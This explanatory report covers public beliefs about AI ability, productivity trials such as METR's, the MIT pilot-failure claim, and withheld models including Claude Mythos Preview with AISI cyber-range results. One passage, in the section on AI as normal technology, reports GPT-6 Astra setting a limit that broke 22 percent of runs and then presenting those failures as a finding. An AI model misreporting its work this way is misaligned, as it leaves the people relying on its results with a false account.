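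Beliefs about jobs are also a poor guide to beliefs about ability, because people can expect an employer to replace workers with software that does the job worse if the software is cheap enough. In Pew's 2024 surveys, the public rated AI lower than the experts did on many tasks, yet 64 percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39 percent of the experts. Truck driving was an exception, where 62 percent of the experts but only 33 percent of the public expected fewer jobs. This is consistent with their different opinions of AI as a driver.

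Moral objections may affect how people answer questions about AI's ability. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan or a college place, which prisoners get parole, or which patients doctors treat first. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent didn't want AI involved at all. Pew's respondents also rated AI lowest on parole decisions. Pew had asked how well AI would make these decisions, but some respondents may have answered whether it should make them.

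Politics also affects how people compare AI with humans. In YouGov's July poll, 52 percent said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 51 percent said it was better than Joe Biden. Respondents put AI ahead of the average person by 4 points, but ahead of Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15. Most Americans lean towards one party or the other, so all three margins are hard to explain as careful judgments of AI. YouGov notes that people were mostly giving the opposing side lower ratings.

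### Why people rate AI too low

Many people have never used a frontier model at full strength. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that 51 percent didn't use chatbots and 24 percent used them every day. Sixty percent read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and for some of them, those summaries are probably the only AI writing they knowingly see. Search engines have to produce the summaries almost instantly and at very low cost, so the summaries are a poor sample of what the best models can do.

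Chatbot users also often see weak versions of AI models. By early 2025, the strongest models on difficult tasks were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But Sam Altman wrote in August 2025 that before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of Plus subscribers were using one on a given day. Just after the release, the shares were 7 and 24 percent. The amount of reasoning can also greatly affect a model's performance, as it did in ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, and users who never change the reasoning setting will not know about the difference.

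Nobody seems to have measured how much this lowers people's opinions. In YouGov's July poll, frequent AI users were more likely than people who rarely or never used it to say it was better than humans at all three kinds of reasoning. Experience with AI may have corrected low opinions, but people who already think highly of AI presumably also use it more. A good test would be to give a random half of a sample the best available model for a month, with some training, and then ask everyone the same questions about AI's abilities.

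People also tend to use AI for easy things. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports that 60 percent of respondents in April had used it to look up the answer to a question, but only 29 percent had used it for help with work and 24 percent to draft or proofread something. A user who asks only for the capital of Australia or a recipe for lentils will notice little difference between an old model and a new one, even if the new one can also do her accounts.

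In the forecasting experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants who saw a statistical model and a human make the same mistake lost confidence in the model faster. Many preferred the human even after seeing the model do better. The models were simple formulas, but something similar happens with newer AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge AI by what is hard for humans. If AI fails at something a person would find easy, they treat the failure as strong evidence that it is bad in general.

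When a person fails at an easy task, it is sensible to infer that they will fail at harder ones. An accountant who can't add probably can't prepare a tax return either. The same inference is much less reliable for a language model, which may miscount the letters in a word and still write a working program. People also share blunders on easy tasks because they are funny, and are less likely to share a correct 40-page analysis, which is hard to show in a screenshot.

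Finally, people are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave participants series such as a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would take the index to about 22,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, or below 2,200 in this example. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

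The evidence that exponential growth bias affects people's forecasts of AI is indirect. The public's forecasts in the LEAP survey imply that the 80 percent time horizon will double only once every seven to eight years after 2026, and the bias could produce a forecast like that. But the median forecasts of experts, who presumably understand exponential growth, also imply a slowdown, to one doubling every two and a half to three years. Forecasters can have other reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money or computing power. Most people have also never seen a series of AI results that they could extrapolate wrongly. A clean test would be to show people METR's early data without saying what it measured, ask them to continue the series, and compare their answers with those of people who knew it was about AI.

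### Why people believe the answers they get

People who have a low opinion of AI in general can still be too quick to believe a well-written answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants questions with language models' answers and explanations, and asked them how likely each answer was to be correct. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were correct.

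People's error in judging a model is their average confidence in its answers minus the share of answers that are correct. For example, if participants gave an average probability of 80 percent and the model was right 65 percent of the time, they would be overconfident by 15 points. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the same uncertainty as the model's internal probabilities, people's estimates improved, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So participants were judging accuracy by the tone and length of the text, rather than believing the model regardless, and fluent explanations misled them.

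In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with AI help. People relied on the AI more when it explained its answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the AI also cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

These experiments used older models. Current models answer the same kinds of questions correctly more often, which leaves less room for overconfidence on those questions. But people now ask harder questions, and errors in a long legal or technical answer are much more difficult to spot. It is unclear whether overconfidence has grown or shrunk overall.

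Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed American adults about ten kinds of work task and found that they used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. They extensively reworked or redid only 5 percent. The outputs may have been good, or the workers may not have checked them carefully. To find out, someone would have to grade a sample of the outputs and compare the grades with what the workers did.

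### Generalizing from one success

People also overestimate AI when they take one success as proof of ability on related tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people a question and whether a respondent had got it right, then asked if they now expected the respondent to get a different question right. They collected about 19,000 judgments across 79 tasks and found that people generalize in consistent, predictable ways. They then compared people's predictions with how language models performed.

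When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people would choose to give them. A user who sees a weak model fail the first few questions doesn't give it the important one. But if a stronger model answers those questions well, the user assumes it can also do the important one, as a human who had answered them probably could. If the model is bad at that task, the user finds out only after relying on it.

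Dreyfuss and Raux found in experiments that people wrongly treated AI's success on a task humans find hard, or its failure on one humans find easy, as highly informative about its overall performance. A user who generalizes this way will have too much or too little confidence in AI, depending on which task she saw last.

People also carry over expectations from older machines. Public First, a British polling firm, found that Americans thought language models were best at math and weakest at sounding sympathetic. A British survey published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024) found the same. Respondents may have been picturing a calculator. In 2024 language models were arguably better at sounding sympathetic than at math, since they wrote warm condolence letters easily but often made mistakes in arithmetic. By late 2026 the belief about math has become much more accurate because models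 have improved, though people probably did not foresee this.

### How one person can make both mistakes

A person can trust a chatbot's answers too much and still underestimate AI. Suppose a man asks a free chatbot 100 questions about his medication, and it gets 30 wrong. Ten of the wrong answers are so silly that he notices. He tells his friends about those ten, and would tell a pollster that AI is much worse than a pharmacist. But he also accepted the other 20 wrong answers, and felt fairly sure of each one. A better model with access to a drug database might have got 95 right. He has never tried it, but his low opinion of "AI" extends to it too.

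People think less of AI in general when they notice its errors, but they still trust individual answers whose errors they miss. Their low general opinion might protect them if they remembered it whenever they read an answer, but they often don't. A poll question about AI reminds them of its famous blunders, but a clear, polite paragraph about their own medication doesn't, and checking it would take time.

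The two mistakes also need different remedies. Better access to strong models and practice on hard tasks would probably raise his estimate of what AI can do, but on their own they could make him trust individual answers even more. To judge how much to trust an answer, he needs signs of uncertainty, such as the reworded explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested, or sources he can open.

### Where the surveys are thin

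The main surveys of perceived ability described here are all American. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) covers more than 30 countries, but it mainly reports whether people think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, whether AI makes them nervous, and whether they trust governments to regulate it. These attitudes vary a lot between Southeast Asia and North America, and beliefs about ability may vary too.

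Most surveys of opinion about AI also offer only a snapshot, and comparable long-run data is rare, according to Our World in Data. Even estimates of how many people use AI depend on the wording of the question. Pew found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026. In the same month, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent had used AI, and Rutgers found that 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool. A person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 counts as a user in some of these polls but not in others.

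Respondents don't all have the same technology in mind, either. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what they thought of first when they heard "AI", chatbots were the most common answer, but about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Claims to know the subject are a weak check. In Gallup's survey 70 percent called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, while in April YouGov (2026) found that only 34 percent could identify "LLM" as "large language model". (One can use a chatbot perfectly well without knowing the abbreviation, so this doesn't prove much about judgment.)

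The biggest gap in the polling is that questions are rarely specific enough to have a right answer. "Better than people at creating software" could mean writing a short script or running a large project for a year. A more useful question would describe one task, a time limit and a budget, and ask how often the best available model would succeed. Researchers could then run the model on that task and score the public as they score forecasters. Pollsters would also have to update the questions often. On November 21, 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked whether AI "will be able to" solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't, weeks after AI had done so.

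## Evidence that AI does less in practice than its scores suggest

In the summer of 2025, three studies and one disappointing product launch gave people reasons to think that AI was overrated. Many people still cite them, but they vary a lot in quality. A careful experiment found that programmers worked more slowly with AI, though they used tools that are now old. A famous figure for how many company AI pilots fail means very little. The best current evidence that AI does less in practice than its scores suggest comes from newer tests of open-ended work and from data on what happens to AI-assisted code inside companies.

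### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run at METR. The 16 participants had each worked on their own open-source project for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. When they could, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

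The trial measured the change in average working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. The outside experts who made forecasts were even further off. The 34 economists expected a reduction of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists expected 38%.

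Fixing the list of jobs in advance made the trial more convincing than many earlier ones. Some of those counted lines of code or updates, which AI can increase without anybody getting more done. Others used artificial exercises, including writing a simple web server, and similar programs had probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and how well the developers already knew the code. Inexperience with Cursor probably wasn't the main cause, because developers who had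 used it before slowed down about as much.

The 95 percent confidence interval ran from +2 to +39 percent, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to newcomers or small projects. Perhaps more important, the developers wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, even though their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated fairly well with the actual times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

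### What METR's later studies changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR called the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had withheld some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

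Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours with it and 20 without. If she submits only the first eight, the trial will find that AI makes no difference to her, although it would cut her total working time from 56 hours to 20. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low. (It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

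The jobs that developers did submit showed only modest gains. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on the jobs where developers had expected AI to help substantially. Readers were less cautious than METR, and Bowley (2026) complained in *METR’s developer productivity research* that people shared the update as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost.

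In a later survey, conducted in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Respondents also thought, looking back, that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey respondents and trial participants did different work, so both results could be right, but self-reported speedups have already proved wrong in one careful trial.

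Records of finished work avoid that problem but bring back the problem of measuring output by counting code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

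The newest study design gives every participant AI, so nobody has a reason to refuse to take part. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on one easily scored task, and it didn't measure how either group would have done without AI. Still, it suggests that a result from early 2025 is a poor guide to what programmers can do with current models.

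### The claim that 95 percent of company pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide* (MIT NANDA, 2025), published in July 2025 by a project at the MIT Media Lab, states in its summary that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95 percent of organizations were "getting zero return". Another passage, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), states that 5 percent of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value". Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune that about 5 percent of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth. These three claims use different standards of success. A pilot that saved a company $200,000 a year would be a success by the first standard but not by the other two.

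The 5 percent seems to come from a count of organizations at each stage of adopting specialized AI systems. According to Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60 percent had evaluated such a system, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had one in production. So 80 percent had never run a pilot that could fail, and a quarter of those that had run one succeeded. The podcaster Rob Wiblin makes the same calculation and adds that to count as a success, a pilot had to meet a very high standard within six months. He also notes that, according to the report, staff at more than 90 percent of the companies regularly used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that the headline figure excludes any benefit from this.

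The sample was also small. The business author Tim Sanders counts 52 interviews and about 150 survey responses collected at four conferences, and he finds no sign that the researchers had access to the companies' accounts. If the percentages describe the 52 interviews, about ten organizations had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded, so one more success would have changed the result noticeably.

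The researchers also had a commercial interest. Wiblin says they were all developing or selling the kind of AI agent technology that the report recommends as the solution. Their figure became the best-known statistic about AI failing. 80,000 Hours, which publishes Wiblin's podcast, lists Forbes, Axios, The Hill and Harvard Business Review among dozens of outlets that repeated it, and Wiblin says it moved markets.

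Many AI pilots surely fail, as do many other software projects. The report didn't compare AI with other new business software over the same period, so it can't show that AI is unusually disappointing.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, compared reasoning models with standard ones on puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well or better with less computation. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. The researchers concluded that reasoning delays this failure but that both kinds of model eventually run into the same fundamental limits. Many readers took this as proof that the models don't really reason.

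One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake about 36 percent of the time and the fifteen-disk one practically never. Its score would collapse as disks were added, even though its understanding of the puzzle hadn't changed.

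*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some models had reached their output limit during the test, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution doesn't make a puzzle hard. It suggested accepting other kinds of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves. Its human co-author thanked Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing", but readers can check for themselves whether a puzzle has a solution.

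The Apple result is still evidence that the models of the time became unreliable when they had to carry out long procedures by themselves, but it is weaker evidence of a permanent limit. Every model on METR's horizon curve also falls towards zero for very long tasks, so how quickly the point of failure moves is more informative than the fact that there is one. That point has moved a long way since June 2025.

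### GPT-5 and the talk of a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and Sam Altman compared using it to talking to a "PhD level expert in anything". The launch went badly. Some of the launch charts had bars that didn't match their numbers. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, behind the 16 percent of xAI's Grok 4. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport recounts that more than 4,000 users petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model. He found GPT-5 only marginally better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. In The Conversation (2025), the AI researcher Michael Rovatsos suggested that the release might mark the beginning of the end for ever more complicated models.

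Part of the problem was that "GPT-5" was several models. A switching system chose how much reasoning each question got, so a user could receive one of the best available answers and then one of the worst in the same conversation. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on one index at its high reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting.

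People who had followed every OpenAI release also expected a huge step from GPT-5 because the number in the name had gone up, but they saw a small one because they were comparing it with recent models. OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, including the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. If ability on some measure doubled every seven months, it would grow about 18-fold over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but by only about 50% over the four months after o3.

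Later progress ruled out a plateau. The best FrontierMath score more than doubled in 2026, and Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent even on the test's hardest problems. Models also improved at ordinary computer work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a computer-use test and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Mollick (2026) was calling Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He still saw areas where it fell well behind people, but said that simple errors and invented facts were no longer the main problem.

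### Gary Marcus's record

Marcus had more reason than most to feel that GPT-5 proved him right, because he had argued for years that larger language models and more training text would bring only limited gains. In *How to Rethink A.I.*, published in The New York Times, he wrote that even very large models sometimes get simple questions wrong because they don't fully understand the concepts they encounter.

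His forecasts for GPT-5 were more balanced than his reputation suggests. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* (2025), he guaranteed that the model would be far better than GPT-4 and that "minds will be blown", but predicted that it would still be hard to control and make many stupid errors. He was right about the errors, and his forecast was more accurate than Altman's talk of experts. If anything, he overestimated how impressed people would be.

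On the day GPT-5 launched, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that the model was obviously not AGI and not the leap people had long expected, which was fair. Two days later, in *GPT-5*, he called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". That essay spread widely, and in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?* he described with satisfaction how the press had come round to his view.

His larger inference has held up less well. In the launch-day post he wrote that "AGI 2027" seemed more remote by the day, but models improved faster over the next year than most forecasters expected. His dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics has also held up poorly.

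Marcus can partly defend his position, because he had said that scaling might not be "all you need", and much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses. But someone who relied on him in August 2025 to predict what AI could do in late 2026 would have badly underestimated it. His remaining claim, that the models still struggle with open-ended work, has held up much better.

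### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for expecting AI to change the world slowly. Their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, doesn't depend on the models being weak. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, though both transformed society. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species whose arrival changes everything at once.

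People often treat four steps in the spread of AI as one. Researchers find a method that gives models a new ability, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organizations eventually change how they work. The last steps are usually the slowest. A model that can read contracts might become a product within months, but a law firm then has to decide who checks its work, what to charge for it and who is liable for a missed clause. A large effect on the cost of legal services may take much longer, especially where rules prevent AI from giving legal advice.

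Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November to announce their new research organization, STABL. They call advanced AI "transformative" and expect it to keep improving quickly. They reject the idea that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI chief executives and even to some of the industry's strongest critics. But they also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. For example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, and they think the next question should be how to speed up the trials.

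They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Their argument about slow institutions doesn't depend on this claim about capability, because hospitals would still take time to reorganize even if agents learned to write excellent papers next year.

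Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that would require a human employee to redo the work.

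Partly finished work saves less effort than the score suggests. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements. A model with a 65 percent chance of meeting each one will meet all ten about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent it will do so 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 90 percent of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can improve for years without making anyone's job much easier and then become very useful rather suddenly.

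Epoch AI has already dropped one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organization now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once models can do them also makes AI look worse on the test over time. A later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that no model met the standard for employees.

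### Why others expect faster effects

One reply comes from the blogger oliviahelens, who suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that's right, it isn't evidence against the essay's claims.

A better argument for fast change starts with AI research itself, because a company that uses AI to build better AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts. People who expect such change therefore give great weight to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate concerns well-defined tasks, and including models from other companies lowers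 it to 1.4 times the earlier pace. METR (2026) also found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Evidence from software companies, which have adopted AI faster than most, supports both sides. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms. They estimated the effects of AI coding tools using differences in when firms adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but the gains didn't fully carry over to software output or employment. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, where a colleague checks each change before it is accepted. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

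Suppose a feature used to take ten hours of staff time: four for planning, four for coding and two for review. AI halves the coding time, but review now takes three hours, so the total falls to nine. The programmers can truthfully say they code twice as fast, but the company gets only 11 percent more features from the same staff time.

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably see this as a typical bottleneck. Their opponents can reply that better models will write code that needs less checking, or do the checking themselves. Chen and Stratton's data can't show which view is right, because it covers only tools firms have already used.

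### Which findings concern capability

A disappointing result mainly reflects how people use AI if the same model would have done well with a better setup or in a better-organized company. If only a better model would have helped, the result reflects AI's capability.

*The Illusion of Thinking* and the view that GPT-5 marked a plateau were both claims about the limits of AI capability, and models have since passed those limits. The NANDA figure reflected how much AI was used, since most of the organizations counted as failures had never run a pilot. METR's first trial reflected both capability and use. The developers spent time on prompting and checking that they could have avoided by not using the AI, which the rules allowed, but the models also produced code that the developers had to reject.

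Epoch AI's tests and the rejected research papers are now the best evidence that frontier models lack some abilities people need at work. The slow change in firms and hospitals mostly reflects how AI is used rather than what it can do. The two can overlap, as in code review, where people have to check AI's work for as long as it makes mistakes that matter.

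## Withheld models and the charge of marketing by fear

When a developer says its newest model is too dangerous to release, some people conclude that AI is more advanced than they thought, while others conclude that the company is advertising. The statement alone is weak evidence that the model is unusually capable, because a company can have reasons to say this about a fairly ordinary model. In the best-known case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, independent tests soon supported much of what the company had said about the model's ability. The evidence on how much harm such a model would do is more mixed.

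### Why a company might hold a model back

If a developer warns that a model could do serious damage by hacking, and is both honest and right about the danger, the model must be good at hacking. Many people also infer that it must be a strong model in general. That seems fairly reasonable here, since finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gives this as the reason for Mythos Preview's strength in security.

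The usual objection is that calling a model dangerous helps to sell it. Customers may want a model powerful enough to be dangerous, and investors may pay more for a share of the company that has it. Legislators may write safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A developer would gain from all of this whether or not its model was dangerous.

Its defenders reply that a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell, which makes withholding a costly signal. The cost depends on how much the company could have sold. Suppose two months of sales would bring in $300 million, and announcing the model without selling it would attract $50 million of other business. Withholding it then costs the company $250 million, which few companies would give up for publicity. But if the company has so few spare chips that it could serve only $40 million worth of customers, withholding the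 model leaves it $10 million better off, and it can present a shortage of computing power as an act of responsibility.

Companies also have other reasons to delay releasing a model. It may be unreliable, or the company may want to use it for its own research before rivals can learn from its outputs. None of these reasons implies that the model is dangerous, but a company might still prefer to talk about danger.

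### What a statement and a test are worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 50 percent chance that a new model is much better at hacking than anything on sale. If it is, there is a 90 percent chance that the company will call it too dangerous to release. If it isn't, the chance is still 60 percent, because saying so has commercial benefits. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so hearing the company's statement moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60 percent.

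An outside body then tests the model. The test passes 90 percent of models that fit the company's description and 10 percent of those that don't. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds that the description is accurate from 1.5:1 to 13.5:1, a probability of about 93 percent. The test alone would have raised the probability from 50 to 90 percent, so the company's statement adds only about three points for anyone who knows the test result.

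Announcing that a model is being withheld would be stronger evidence if withholding cost the company more. If it were so expensive that a company with an ordinary model would withhold it only 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5, and the announcement alone would raise belief in the company's claim from 50 percent to about 82 percent.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the statement and the test are independent, given whether the claim is true. Among ordinary models, for example, those that companies call dangerous must be no more likely to pass the test than the rest. This assumption would fail if the company had already run the same test in private and always made its announcement when it knew the model would pass. The announcement would then add no evidence beyond the pass itself, and belief in the claim would end up at 90 percent instead of 93.

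### GPT-2

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company published a small version but withheld the full one, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment. Some researchers accused OpenAI of spreading fear to get attention.

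OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own version using about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI claimed that GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models and that it might lead to a flood of harmful text. The first claim was true, and anyone who took the announcement as a sign of fast progress in language models was right. The second looks bad because the flood didn't come from GPT-2, and people often cite this as proof that such warnings are empty, but OpenAI had said only that it might happen. With later models, too, it helps to judge claims about ability separately from claims about harm.

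### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it to the public. It gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain such software. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and that the company therefore wanted to give defenders a head start.

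Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was the company's first for a model that it wasn't selling commercially. The card gives critics plenty to check, which makes it better evidence than a press release, but Anthropic chose the tests and wrote up the results. Outsiders could verify few of the flaws at first, but that doesn't show whether the claim was true, because a responsible company waits to publish flaws until somebody has had time to fix them.

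Withholding the model probably cost Anthropic less than it seems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, but the free use would have cost the company less than its stated value if its prices included a profit. Participants could also buy access at $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), about three times the $40 that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives as the top public price in November. Several of the partners were also the kind of large customer any AI company would want to impress. The public had to wait about two months for another frontier model from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June.

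Critics, including Gary Marcus, accused Anthropic of manipulation. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, began tracking the results in April. He was surprised by how little evidence came with the launch and wondered whether it was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". The suspicion was reasonable, since Anthropic stood to gain from the attention and has since sold shares to the public. That motive is a reason to give Anthropic's own claims less weight, but it isn't evidence of what an independent tester would find.

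### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in April using its own tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level security puzzles. No model had completed any of these puzzles before April 2025.

The institute also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practice attacks. It represents a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

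That was good evidence that the model was better at hacking than its predecessors but, as AISI explained, weaker evidence of danger. The network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it began with access to the network. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems.

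OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up within weeks. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives average scores on the expert puzzles of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges, and that the institute concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. These results make Mythos Preview look less special, but they also support Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would soon spread, and make it less likely that the company had invented them.

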